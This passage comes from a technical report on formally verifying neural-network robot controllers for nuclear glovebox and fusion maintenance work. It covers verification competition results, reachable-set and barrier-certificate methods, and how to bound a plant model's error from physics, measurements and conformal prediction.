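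In the worst case, the inputs to a network's n ReLUs have 2ⁿ combinations of positive and negative, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so the difficulty comes from the problem itself rather than a poor choice of method. A proposed violation is quick to check, but no known method quickly finds one, or rules one out, in every case.

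For one set of problems in the 2026 competition, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 logic puzzles. Solving each one means setting up to 100 variables to true or false so that a list of short conditions is satisfied. He turned each puzzle into a ReLU network that violates the property being checked exactly where the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle, and computer scientists have searched for decades without finding a method that is. Four tools nevertheless settled all 100. A particular network can still be easy to verify, even though the theorem rules out any guarantee about how long the next one will take.

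### What the tools can handle

The benchmark with the longest history is ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, that take in five quantities, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, and score five possible manoeuvres. One property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when the other aircraft is distant and slower. Katz and colleagues' tool took more than four and a half days of computing to prove this for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions with a limit of about two minutes per question, many of them in less than three seconds.

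The competition has also grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams and 25 sets of problems. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 30 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving that the required property held or by finding a violation.

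| Problem set | Parameters per network | What the tool has to settle | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Whether advice is right across a range of encounters | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | Whether changing between one pixel and all of them can alter an image's label | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Whether slight changes to a small image can alter its label | 160 of 200 |
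| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The same, for changes of one brightness level in 255 | 123 of 200 |

A network's size alone does not reliably indicate how hard it is to verify. The tool settled every question about a network with 138 million parameters, but failed on more than a third of those about transformers over a thousand times smaller. Transformers, the type of network behind most large AI models, multiply intermediate results together, and straight lines approximate products poorly. The amount of variation in the input also matters, since changing a single pixel leaves most ReLUs firmly positive or negative. These scores do not show typical success rates, because the people who set the CIFAR-100 and transformer problems removed the easiest ones.

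Engineers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, contributed image classifiers trained with recent methods of this kind. One was trained to tolerate changes of up to 2 brightness levels in 255. It labelled 83.5% of test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% of the pictures would keep their correct label under any such change. For a similar network trained to tolerate 8 levels, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. The second network therefore mislabelled about four pictures in ten, an error rate that would make a waste sorter useless.

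A verifier is a program, so it can contain mistakes. The organisers marked 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, as incorrect or missing a valid counterexample. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, far more than the winner. But it gave ten incorrect results on other problems, and the transformer set contains almost no known violations that could expose a false proof. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems with no incorrect results, and its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding agent. That suggests tools will keep improving quickly, but a dutyholder would still need a reason to trust one. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. An independent assessor could then rely on the small checking program without examining the large one that found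 the proof.

### A correct network can still hit the window

Suppose the verifier proves that the motion controller never commands more than 100 millimetres per second when the clearance is between 20 and 30 millimetres. The arm approaches from further away and is moving at 250 millimetres per second when the clearance falls to 30 millimetres. Even if the controller now commands a full stop, the arm needs almost 41 millimetres to stop, so it hits the glass. The controller satisfied the property throughout, but the property limits only the commanded speed, not the speed at which the arm is already moving.

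A network can also violate a property without being dangerous. Katz and colleagues checked that "clear of conflict" was never the worst-scored advice when the other aircraft was distant and slower, and found violations in 35 networks. They later judged the violations acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice.

To prove that the arm will not hit the window, engineers have to analyse the closed loop, in which the network's command moves the arm and the new position becomes the network's next input. *ARCH-COMP*, a yearly friendly competition, tests tools that do this. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) includes results for VerticalCAS, a set of nine small networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend. The tools examined four starting rates of descent. The aircraft avoided a near-collision from two of them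 if the pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations, but from only one if the pilot always chose the worst. Because the networks were the same in both cases, studying them alone could not have revealed this difference.

### Computing where the arm could go

The usual method computes reachable sets, each containing every state that a system such as the glovebox arm could be in at a given time.

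1. Start with a set that contains every state the arm might begin in, for example with each joint within half a degree of its nominal angle.
2. Bound the commands that the network could give from any state in the set.
3. Use the plant model to find a new set that contains every state those commands could lead to during the next control period, and widen it by the model's error bound.
4. Check that nothing in the set touches the window, then return to step 2 with the new set.

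If the error bound holds and the sets stay clear of the window until the movement ends, the arm cannot hit the window. Engineers must obtain that bound separately, and the competition mostly does not test how they do so. Of its 12 benchmarks, only a simple model of a car includes an explicit error term, which is at most 0.0001. Most of the others treat their equations of motion as exact.

Exact reachable sets are usually too complicated to compute, so the tools use simpler shapes that are slightly too big. This is safe, because a set that is too big can only raise false alarms. But each round starts from the previous round's enlarged set, so the excess can grow very quickly. Let x be the gripper's signed distance from its target in centimetres, and suppose that in each round the controller commands a correction u = −0.5x. The new distance is x + u, which is half the old one. If x starts between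 −1 and 1, ten rounds bring it within a thousandth of a centimetre of zero.

Interval arithmetic gives a very different answer. With x between −1 and 1 and u between −0.5 and 0.5, it puts the new distance between −1.5 and 1.5, because it ignores the fact that the correction always points towards the target. After ten rounds the computed set extends 58 centimetres in each direction, which in a glovebox would include the window.

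The remedy is to describe the command as a function of the state. If bound propagation shows that u equals −0.5x to within 0.05, the new distance is 0.5x to within 0.05, and the computed set shrinks towards 0.1 centimetres either side of the target. The tool CROWN-Reach does this by combining straight-line bounds on the network with polynomial approximations of the plant's motion. Another tool, CORA, uses flexible shapes called polynomial zonotopes. Tools can also divide the starting set into small boxes and analyse each one separately, though this takes more computing.

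### What the closed-loop tools have solved

| Problem and duration | State variables | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Car keeping a safe distance, 5 s | 6 | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
| Drone rising to a set height, 5 s | 12 | CORA took 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach 58 minutes; JuliaReach could not prove it |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, 6 s | 4 | CORA took 412 seconds and CROWN-Reach 135; JuliaReach could not prove it |
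| Same robot, network trained for robustness | 4 | All four tools proved it, in 2 to 33 seconds |
| Pole balanced on a cart, 10 s | 4 | CORA proved it only for a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking, 40 s | 4 | Nobody has proved it |

The controllers have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, so they are much smaller than networks that verifiers can analyse in isolation. The drone is the most encouraging comparison for the glovebox, because an arm with six joints also has 12 state variables: six angles and six speeds. The controller for the pole on the cart acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 rounds in ten seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control steps make the computed sets too large. An arm that receives 100 commands a second could face the same problem, because it would go through 500 rounds in a five-second movement.

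In the docking problem, simulated spacecraft appear to behave well, but CORA's reachable set "explodes over time". The organisers attribute this to the safety rule, a speed limit that varies nonlinearly with distance. JuliaReach proved that the rule holds for a starting set with half the range of speeds. A dutyholder cannot tell from a result like CORA's whether the controller is unsafe or the method is too coarse.

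Training strongly affects how long a proof takes. For the obstacle problem, the first network was trained on single states and the second on whole sets of possible states at a time, which cut CORA's proof time from nearly seven minutes to about two seconds. An operator that wants a proof should therefore plan for it before training begins, because a supplier's finished controller may be needlessly hard to verify.

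Outside these competitions, researchers still rarely apply formal methods to robots with learned components. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) examined 181 papers published between 2007 and 2024 and found 31 that did so. The trend is upwards, but no more than six of the 31 are from 2024.

### Training a certificate with the controller

Engineers can avoid the growing sets by looking for a certificate, a function of the state that proves safety through a check of a single time step. One kind is a barrier function h, which must be negative at every unsafe state. Whenever h is zero or more, it must also be zero or more after the controller acts and the system moves. A system that starts with h at zero or more can then never become unsafe.

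For the gripper whose distance |x| from the target halves each round, suppose that any distance over 1 centimetre is unsafe. The function h = 1 − |x| works because it is negative beyond 1 centimetre and halving x never decreases it. This argument covers every future round, and nothing accumulates from one round to the next.

Engineers usually can't guess such a function for a real controller, so they train a second network to serve as h. They may train it together with the controller, adjusting both until the conditions appear to hold. Training checks only a sample of states, so a verifier must then confirm that the candidate meets the conditions over the whole region. The cersyve problem set in the 2026 verification competition combines the controller, the plant model and the candidate into one network for this check. Three tools settled all 12 problems, and six of the candidates failed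 to meet the conditions. Looking right after training is therefore weak evidence that a candidate is valid.

Another set of 80 problems concerns Lyapunov functions for a drone that moves in a vertical plane. A Lyapunov function is a certificate that keeps decreasing as a system settles to its target. Two tools settled all 80, and no other tool proved any of them. To make the problems easier for verifiers, the drone's equations of motion were replaced with a small network trained to imitate them, so the proofs apply directly only to that network. Extending them to the original equations would require a bound on the network's error, and extending them to a real drone would also require a bound on the error in the equations.

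A certificate covers unlimited time, while a reachable-set calculation covers a few seconds from one starting set. But the verifier has to check the certificate across the whole region of states, and the tasks in cersyve have only two to six state variables. Failing to find a certificate does not prove that a controller is unsafe, since a safe controller may need a more complicated certificate. For the sorting arm, reachable sets would suit a short movement between known positions, and a certificate would suit a rule that must hold all day, such as staying out of the space around the gloves.

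### Rounding and timing

Most proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, so a sum can depend on the order in which the computer adds its terms. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that rounding in their tool meant its results were not completely guaranteed. The 2026 competition organisers faced the same problem when they checked violations. Earlier rules allowed a small tolerance on the property itself, so one tool could prove a property while another reported a violation, and both could count as correct. The new rules require each input to be checked against the exact region, but results very close to a limit can still depend on the software that runs the network.

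The gap caused by rounding is fairly easy to manage. An engineer who needs a limit of 100 millimetres per second can prove a limit of 99 and show that rounding adds no more than 1. The French verifier PyRAT accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, according to its developers. The proof must also cover the network that the robot actually runs, because a supplier that compresses the weights to fit a smaller computer has made a different network.

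Assumptions about timing can change a verification result more than rounding does. Most closed-loop tools model the controller as reading its sensors at intervals and holding each command until the next reading, as the benchmarks specify. The tool immrax models it as responding continuously. On a simple pendulum, the other three tools proved that the controller met its requirement, while immrax found a violation. Both results may be correct, because they describe different systems. More computing power would not remove the disagreement, so an engineer has to find out which assumption matches the real robot.

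### Why nobody can define "all real scenes"

A proof about a neural network that labels camera images must specify the set of images it covers. For a glovebox camera, that set should include every image the camera could really produce, with any item in any position behind a clouded window, but nobody has a formula that separates those images from the rest. Engineers cannot avoid the problem by requiring the right label for every possible image, because nearly all possible images are meaningless noise and have no right label. This is true even of a colour image 32 pixels square, which consists of 3,072 numbers.

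Most verification work covers a set of images that can be defined, namely those made by slightly brightening or darkening each pixel of one photograph. This is a reasonable description of sensor noise, but it leaves out most of what changes in a glovebox. If a shiny can moves one centimetre across a dark floor, the pixels along its edge may jump from 20 to 200 on the brightness scale. A set wide enough to allow that jump in every pixel would also include pictures of completely different objects, and the property to be proved would be false. Each proof also covers only images close to one photograph, so even a thousand proofs would leave the images between those small sets unchecked.

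Some researchers describe changes to an image in physical terms, such as camera movement. The MetaRoom problems in the 2026 competition use detailed 3D scans of indoor scenes to calculate how an image changes when the camera moves. The winning tool proved that the network's label stayed the same in 93 of 100 problems. But the movements were of the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. A camera bolted to a glovebox would probably shift by more than that when a robot arm moved.

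Some verification problems use a second network to generate the camera images. In one problem set, a controller steers an aircraft along a taxiway by camera. An image generator supplies the controller's pictures, so the combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers that vary the appearance of the scene. Several tools solved all 60 problems. This approach makes the range of inputs easy to define, but the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce. If the generator never learned to produce glare on wet tarmac, the proof does not cover it, and only a comparison with real photographs could reveal the omission.

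For the sorting arm, the most practical choice may be to leave images out of the proof. Engineers could assume that the vision system reports each item's position to within 10 millimetres, then prove that the motion controller is safe for any error within that limit. This makes the assumption explicit and gives testers something to measure. However, the vision system will sometimes be wrong by more than 10 millimetres, and the safety case needs a figure for how often, which is subject to the usual limits of testing.

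### Contact and very large networks

None of the 12 closed-loop benchmarks involves contact with objects, but most of the sorting arm's work does. Suppose a rigid item meets the window and the force rises by 100 newtons for each further millimetre of movement. If the computed set leaves the gripper's position uncertain by one millimetre, the force could be anything from 0 to 100 newtons, and nobody can prove that it stays below a limit of 50. At each place where two objects might meet, they can also be apart, sticking or sliding. Five such places give 243 combinations to follow, and the number may multiply at every step.

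Better methods could reduce that part of the difficulty, as they did for networks with 300 ReLUs. Faster computers cannot determine the friction of a corroded can or the exact shape of a torn bag, so the engineer has to assume a range for each. A range wide enough to be believable may include cases in which the arm would drop the item. The verifier would then be correct to report a violation, and the requirement or the gripper would have to change.

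Vision-language-action policies combine most of these problems. They are large networks, often with billions of parameters, that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. By comparison, the best verifier failed on more than a third of the transformer problems, and those transformers had fewer than 80,000 parameters. That gap may shrink, but progress on closed loops has lately been slow. In 2026 JuliaReach became up to about three times faster on several problems, but the tools could solve essentially the same problems as in 2025.

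Even with unlimited computing power, an engineer would still have to specify the property to be proved. For an instruction such as "put the leaking can in the left-hand container", that means defining every image that shows a leaking can and every movement that counts as handling it safely. Properties that do not depend on the scene are far easier to prove. If a few lines of ordinary code cap every commanded speed at 100 millimetres per second, no command that reaches the motors will exceed that limit, whichever network produced it.

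## Modelling the robot and bounding the model's error

A line of code can cap the speed that a controller commands, but the arm may still move later or further than the command intended. A proof about where the arm goes therefore depends on the plant model and its error bound:

x′ = f(x, u) + w, with |w| ≤ ε

As before, f(x, u) is the predicted next state, w is everything the prediction missed and ε is the bound.

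The inequality has to hold for every state and command in the operating domain, at every step, for as long as the safety case relies on it. Engineers can let ε vary, with a smaller value in open space and a larger one near the walls, but they have to justify each value.

To measure the model's error, w, researchers run the robot and subtract the predicted state from the measured one. The measurements have errors too. If each position reading may be wrong by up to 0.2 millimetres, a step that looks 1 millimetre off may really be up to 1.4 millimetres off, because the sensor may have misread both the start and the end.

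### Where the error comes from

The figures in this table are illustrative and assume that the glovebox arm is reaching out one metre.

| Source | What happens | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | A joint sticks, then slips | A small correction does nothing and the next one goes too far |
| Backlash | The motor turns slightly before the gear teeth meet | 0.05° of play at the shoulder moves the gripper 0.9 mm |
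| Cable drag | Cables and the protective sleeve pull on the arm | The pull changes whenever the sleeve folds differently |
| Delay | The arm responds late | At 250 mm per second, 20 milliseconds amounts to 5 mm |
| Unknown payload | A heavy item bends the arm | An extra 5 kg lowers the gripper about 2.5 mm |
| Contact | A held item touches something | A rod catches the rim of a bin and pivots |
| Sensor error | The prediction starts from the wrong position | Every later position is shifted |
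| Heat and radiation | Parts expand, harden or wear | A model that was accurate last year is no longer accurate |

Some of these errors repeat, so engineers can measure them and add them to f, which makes w smaller. For example, an arm sags by the same amount each time it holds the same weight in the same pose. Backlash, however, depends on which way the motor last turned, so the gripper can end up in either of two places for the same motor reading and command. Unless the model tracks that direction, more data will not remove the difference, and the bound has to cover it.

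### Long arms and heavy loads

These errors are much larger in fusion maintenance. An arm proposed for DEMO, a planned European demonstration power station, would be about 30 metres long and carry about a tonne (McGarrigle, Flynn and colleagues, *Analysis of Existing and Proposed Maintenance Deployment Systems Towards DEMO MPD Development*). Other machines would have to remove DEMO's blanket segments, the thick components that line the vessel and absorb neutrons. Each segment is over 10 metres long and weighs more than 80 tonnes. *Precision Control of a Slender High Payload 22 DoF Nuclear Robot System* (Burroughes, Keep and colleagues, 2018) gives the clearance around them as 20 millimetres. *Vibration Suppression in Collaborative Flexible Payload Manipulation Using Passive Force Control* (Abderrahim, Rosales and colleagues, 2026) gives an expected clearance of less than 10 millimetres.

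Burroughes and colleagues also put the segments' temperature at over 100°C. A 10-metre piece of steel lengthens by nearly 10 millimetres when it warms by 80 degrees, so an error in the assumed temperature could use up much of the clearance.

*Mechanical Design and Error Prediction of a Flexible Manipulator System* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes a 10-metre arm for EAST, a Chinese tokamak. The arm's flexibility causes position errors of up to 200 millimetres, so it can only work safely in the middle of the vessel. The team mounted one of the arm's segments on a test bench, applied 272 combinations of loads and measured how it bent. They fitted a small neural network to 243 of the results and tested it on the other 29, where its predictions were 2% to 6% off. If the same percentages applied to the 200-millimetre error, 4 to 12 millimetres would remain. But the complete arm has five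 segments, and the bench tests did not measure how their errors combine.

The best published measurements come from a robot arm built for Fukushima Daiichi, the Japanese power station where three reactors melted down in 2011. IRID (2026), the research institute that developed the arm, says it is 22 metres long, weighs 4.6 tonnes and derives from British technology for fusion maintenance. IRID's *Development of Technology for Detailed Investigation inside Primary Containment Vessel (PCV)* (2025) reports trials in a full-size mock-up, where operators steered partly by a virtual-reality display of the arm and its surroundings.

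At first, the real arm strayed up to 98 millimetres from its position on the display. The engineers then changed the control system to use angle sensors on the motor shafts instead of on the joints' output shafts. The largest deviation from the display fell to 6 millimetres, after a correction. The largest deviation from a laser reference line fell from 92 to 15 millimetres, though the later figure comes from only three runs.

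Clearance depends on the positions of both the arm and the obstacles, so an accurate arm position does not guarantee an accurate clearance estimate. The team scanned the mock-up with a laser, under a water spray that imitated reactor conditions, and loaded the scans into the display. They then compared seven displayed clearances with the real ones. Four of these comparisons follow.

| Where the arm was | Real clearance | Displayed clearance |
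|---|---|---|
| Passing through the platform opening | 80 mm | 77 mm |
| At the support frame, while reaching the bottom | 240 mm | 0 mm |
| At the platform opening, while reaching the bottom | 40 mm | 86 mm |
| At the control-rod equipment, while reaching the bottom | 50 mm | 118 mm |

The display can lead to a collision if it overstates the clearance, whereas an understatement delays the work. The worst overstatement was 68 millimetres. If the operators had required the display to show more clearance than that, they would have had to abandon three of the seven moves, all of which were possible. They confirmed those gaps with cameras instead, and IRID plans to combine cameras and scans in the same way at the reactor. For a formal proof, engineers would have to turn the camera check into another stated bound.

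### Deriving a bound from physics

Engineers can derive a bound by limiting each source of error and adding up the limits. In the glovebox example, backlash, delay and an extra 5-kilogram load contribute up to 0.9, 5 and 2.5 millimetres, for a total of 8.4 millimetres. This sum is a worst-case bound because it allows for all three errors being at their largest at once. Some engineers would instead take the square root of the sum of the squares, which gives 5.7 millimetres. That figure is reasonable for typical errors that vary independently, but the actual error can exceed it.

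The sum is valid only if the list is complete. Herschmann, Milella and colleagues are unusually open about what they left out of their model in *Investigation into optimal feedforward control for remote handling of tokamak breeding blankets*. To imitate a blanket segment, they used an industrial arm to swing a thin, 1.57-metre aluminium beam with a 3.5-kilogram mass on its tip. Their model ignored internal damping, twisting and sideways bending, and assumed that the beam bent only slightly. It also left out the robot's dynamics, although they checked separately that the robot followed its commands closely.

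The real beam lost its fast vibrations sooner than the model predicted, because the model had no internal damping. This made the prediction pessimistic, but leaving out twisting could make it optimistic. Other small mismatches left the beam swinging after a movement that should have brought it to rest. The team reduced the swing by reshaping the command to avoid exciting the beam's natural frequency, and the tip then settled with an average error of 0.039°. The same tilt would move the far end of a rigid 10-metre blanket by almost 7 millimetres, most of the clearance that Abderrahim and colleagues expect. This is not an upper bound, because the worst-case error would be larger than the average.

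Some guarantees need very little numerical information. Abderrahim and colleagues consider two robots carrying a flexible load, one leading and the other following its movements. They model the load as a mass on a spring and the following robot as a mass with damping. If the leader applies no force, the total energy E changes at the rate

dE/dt = −Bv² − bs²

where v is the follower's speed, s is the rate at which the spring stretches, and B and b are the damping of the follower and the load. Neither term can be positive, so the energy never increases. They prove that the system is stable for any positive masses and spring stiffness, provided that the follower supplies some damping. A blanket that has become less stiff over years of use would therefore not invalidate the proof. But the proof still assumes that one mass and one spring describe the load adequately, and it does not establish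 how far the load swings before it settles. A team with a 10-millimetre gap needs that distance.

### Narrowing the model with measurements

Engineers can also use bounded-error identification, which means measuring the robot and discarding every version of the model that is inconsistent with the measurements. Suppose the glovebox arm sags in proportion to the load, and the gauge is never wrong by more than 0.1 millimetres. A 2-kilogram load produces a reading of 1.0 millimetre, so the true sag is between 0.9 and 1.1 millimetres, or 0.45 to 0.55 millimetres per kilogram. A 5-kilogram load produces a reading of 2.6 millimetres, which narrows the range to 0.50 to 0.54 millimetres per kilogram. A 4-kilogram item must therefore lower the gripper by between 2.0 and 2.16 millimetres.

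If the second reading had been 3.0 millimetres, the ranges would not have overlapped, and the engineers would have known that an assumption was false. But overlapping ranges do not show that the assumptions are true. A joint that sags in proportion to the load up to 5 kilograms may sag more than proportionally at 8, and nothing in the data would show that the calculated range was wrong.

Real systems have many more unknowns. Burroughes and colleagues measured friction, stiffness, mass and centre of gravity joint by joint on TARM, a large arm originally built for JET and now used for testing. Chen, Lopez Pulgarin and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Attenuating Real-Time Vibration Control of a Flexible Long-Reach Robot Manipulator*, studied an industrial arm mounted on the end of a 6-metre steel boom, a system designed to reach through a small hole in a wall at Sellafield. They struck the boom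 with an instrumented hammer in four configurations, worked out how it vibrated, and allowed for uncertainty when they designed the controller. The controller reduced vibration by an average of 80%. The arm stayed in one pose throughout the hammer tests, so applying the results to other poses means assuming, or showing, that the boom behaves similarly in them.

### Extending the measurements to untested states

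A Gaussian process is a statistical method that estimates the model's error at untested points from nearby measurements. At each point it gives a best estimate μ and a standard deviation σ, which grows with distance from the data. Engineers can add μ to the model as a correction. Under suitable assumptions, they can also show that, with a chosen probability, the true error lies within βσ of μ everywhere in the region at once, where β is a scaling factor.

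The main assumption is smoothness. Suppose the error typically varies by 2 millimetres, and the engineers assume that it changes gradually over distances of about ℓ. In a common version of the method, one exact measurement leaves a standard deviation, in millimetres, at distance d of

σ = 2√(1 − e^(−d²/ℓ²))

With ℓ set to 100 millimetres, σ is 0.2 at a point 10 millimetres from the measurement. If the error really changes over 10 millimetres, σ should be 1.6 there, eight times as large. Engineers usually estimate ℓ from the same measurements, which may not include the place where the error changes abruptly. To choose β, they also need an upper limit on how rough the true error can be, which they cannot get from data alone.

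A Lipschitz bound makes the smoothness assumption explicit by requiring a constant L such that the errors at any two states differ by at most L times the distance between them. If every state is within r of a tested one, the error anywhere is at most the largest measured error plus L × r. For example, if the largest measured error is 2 millimetres, L is 0.05 and r is 20 millimetres, the bound is 3 millimetres. Unlike the Gaussian-process bound, the Lipschitz bound holds with certainty if L is correct and the measurements are exact.

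L is hard to find. The steepest change between any two measurements gives only a lower bound on L, because the error may change more steeply between them. When a rod catches the rim of a bin, the error can jump by several millimetres over a tiny distance, so L would have to be very large. The number of tests is also a problem. Covering every combination of ten angles for each of six joints takes a million tests, or 12 days at one per second. Adding ten speeds for each joint raises this to a trillion tests and about 32,000 years.

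### Conformal prediction and the next thousand steps

In conformal prediction, engineers collect the model's past errors and use one of the largest as the limit for the next. The method needs neither a physical theory nor smoothness, but it assumes that past and future errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

Suppose they have 999 past errors. The next error makes 1,000, each equally likely to be the largest. The next error therefore has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding all the earlier ones, so the largest past error is an upper bound on it with a probability of at least 99.9%.

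A robot must stay safe over many steps. At 100 commands a second, it takes 1,000 steps in ten seconds. If each step has a 0.001 chance of an excessive error, the simplest upper bound on the chance of at least one such error is the sum of the individual risks, 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. This bound guarantees nothing, because no probability can exceed 1.

A more careful calculation does not help much. There are 1,999 errors, 999 past and 1,000 future, and each is equally likely to be the largest. The chance that the largest is a future error is therefore 1,000/1,999, or about 50%. To cover all 1,000 future steps with a probability of 99.9%, the engineers would need 999,000 past errors.

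A robot could record that many in under three hours, but they would not be exchangeable with the steps to come. Successive steps involve the same item in nearly the same pose, so one large error tends to follow another. It is sounder to treat each complete movement as one observation and record its largest error. The largest of 999 such errors then bounds the error throughout the next movement with a probability of 99.9%. An arm that makes 40,000 movements a year should exceed that bound up to about 40 times a year. Not every such error would cause a collision, but matching the illustrative target of one hard knock in 400,000 movements would take 399,999 past movements, or ten years of work.

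By the same rule, a short trial can establish little. In the best case, the probability that the next error is no larger than the largest of Shi and colleagues' 29 test errors is 29/30, or about 97%. The probability that a fourth IRID run would deviate no more than the largest deviation in the first three is only 75%.

Exchangeability is easily lost, for example if a new canister contains heavier items or a gear wears. Retraining can also invalidate the data, because the new controller may move faster or use different poses, where the model is less accurate.

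### The simulator as a plant model

A simulator is a plant model too, and it has its own error. If the simple model in a proof stays within 3 millimetres of the simulator, and the simulator stays within 4 millimetres of the real arm, the simple model is within 7 millimetres of the real arm. Engineers can investigate the first gap with millions of simulated runs, but they can measure the second only on real equipment.

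Imrie and Stefanakos expect evidence on the physics engine, the software that calculates motion and forces. This evidence has to cover two questions, one of which is whether the engine solves its equations accurately. A simulator advances in small time steps, and a step that is too long produces errors, so engineers shorten it until the answer stops changing. Herschmann and colleagues made a similar comparison when planning movements. Steps of 0.025 seconds gave results close to those from steps of 0.005 seconds, but longer steps produced much larger tracking errors.

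The equations must also include the effects that matter. UKAEA's *LongOps Project Report* (2025), an account of a British-Japanese project on long-reach robots, says that common commercial physics engines cannot simulate flexible arms. The project team therefore built its own engine and used it to simulate a small test rig, a UKAEA arm over 10 metres long, and the 22-metre Fukushima arm. The team built the small rig to validate the method. This validation is good evidence for the method but does not give an error bound for the 22-metre arm.

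To show that the simulated glovebox matches the real one, engineers have to measure the real box, including friction, camera positions, lighting and the reach of the gloves. York's laboratory mock-up, for example, has a makeshift glass wall that causes visual problems for the cameras. The engineers should then compare the simulator with the real arm on movements they did not use to adjust the simulator. They should include the quantities that the safety case relies on, such as how hard the arm presses on the window, because a simulator that correctly predicts how many items the arm sorts may still be wrong about that force.

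Developers often train a controller in randomised simulation. They change the friction, weights, delays and lighting between attempts so that the controller cannot rely on one set of conditions. This often helps it work on a real robot, but it does not provide an error bound. The ranges are the developers' guesses. If they vary the friction coefficient from 0.2 to 0.8, the training does not cover an oily can with a coefficient of 0.1. Varying the friction also cannot make up for an effect the simulator leaves out, such as the bending of an arm it treats as rigid.

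Even inside the ranges, training covers only a sample of the combinations of values and rewards good average performance. Engineers could use the ranges as assumptions in a proof, but they would first need measurements from the real box to show that the real values lie within them.

### What digital twins add

A digital twin is a model of one particular machine, usually kept up to date with data from it. Burroughes and colleagues call their model of TARM a "validated digital twin" because they based it on measurements of that arm. They use it to test control software before risking the hardware. The LongOps project built tools that feed live sensor data into a virtual copy of the workplace, compare 3D scans to show what has moved, and monitor the clearance between the arm and its surroundings.

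The most useful feature for an error bound is a continuous record of predictions and measurements. The difference between them at each step is a new measurement of w. If this difference grows over several weeks, engineers may discover a worn joint before the error reaches ε. In IRID's trials, for example, the motor sensor on one joint gave a different reading when the arm returned to its home position, while a sensor beyond the gears read almost the same as before. IRID attributes this discrepancy to ageing in the drive unit. An operator who had recorded only one of the two sensors could have missed it.

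A twin can also display an estimate that looks like a measurement. *Simulating and visualizing deflections* describes software for ITER's maintenance equipment that shows operators how far the structure bends in places with no sensors. The software estimates the bending from beam theory and measurements of the real structure. This may be the best available method, but the screen will not show a bend that the theory does not predict.

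Automatic updates to the twin can also invalidate a proof. If an update changes the estimated stiffness of a joint, a proof based on the old model no longer applies unless it also covered the new value. The dutyholder can freeze the model used in the proof and use the twin to check that model, or prove the property for a range of stiffness values and stop work if the estimate leaves that range.

### Why data are scarcest where they matter most

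Recording 100 measurements a second is easy while the arm moves through empty space. Hard contacts are rare and may break something, and an arm that avoids the window never collects data about hitting it. A large data set can therefore contain millions of ordinary steps but no examples of the event the safety case is about.

Fusion engineers have even less evidence to work from. McGarrigle and colleagues put the dose rate inside DEMO at about 2,000 grays an hour four weeks after shutdown, and conclude that nobody has demonstrated any of the arms they reviewed in a comparable environment. UKAEA's *Advancing Fusion Remote Maintenance* describes a new signal converter designed to withstand a total dose of a million grays, which it would receive in about 500 hours at that rate. It also notes that high radiation degrades mechanical components and polymers, so an arm's friction and stiffness may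 change during a single maintenance campaign.

The robot's load also changes. Abderrahim and colleagues expect blankets to have lost their rigidity by the time robots remove them, and gamma radiation makes it hard to attach sensors to measure how they bend. Engineers can test new blankets and irradiate small samples, but they may first measure a full-size used blanket when a robot starts to lift it.

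Faults are hard to anticipate even after years of trials. IRID's team rehearsed recovering the Fukushima arm after several kinds of motor failure. *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2026), from the site's owner, TEPCO, reports that engineers replaced parts that had deteriorated with age. TEPCO (2026) then reported in July that checks outside the reactor had found that a mechanism for holding one joint in position would not disengage, and that the joint's motor needed replacing. The arm entered the containment vessel on 2 October, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026).

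Engineers can fill some of the gaps by deliberately disconnecting a motor, pressing a sharp item into a spare glove or driving the arm into a sample window. Imrie, who worked on York's glovebox arm, calls such destructive tests invaluable because they help show that a team understands how its system behaves. Engineers can also use them to bound the model's error for a particular fault.

The dutyholder also has to decide whether ε should cover faults. If a joint seizes when the model predicts that the gripper will move at 250 millimetres per second, a prediction made one second ahead is wrong by 250 millimetres. Making ε large enough to include that error would rule out most useful work in a glovebox. If ε excludes faults, it can stay at a few millimetres, but the dutyholder then needs another way to detect the seized joint and stop the arm safely.

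## From an error bound to a safety guarantee

To prove that the arm will not hit the wall, engineers assume that the model's error pushes the arm towards the wall as hard as the error bound allows at every moment, and show that the arm still stays clear. The proof does not apply to the real arm if the bound is smaller than the real error, but a bound that is too large stops the arm from getting close enough to anything to do its job.

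### The robust barrier condition

The arm is safe as long as its barrier function h never becomes negative. For a system that moves continuously, engineers can guarantee this by limiting how fast h falls:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here the gain α is a positive number. The arm may approach the wall quickly while h is large, but the permitted approach speed falls to zero as h does, so h never becomes negative.

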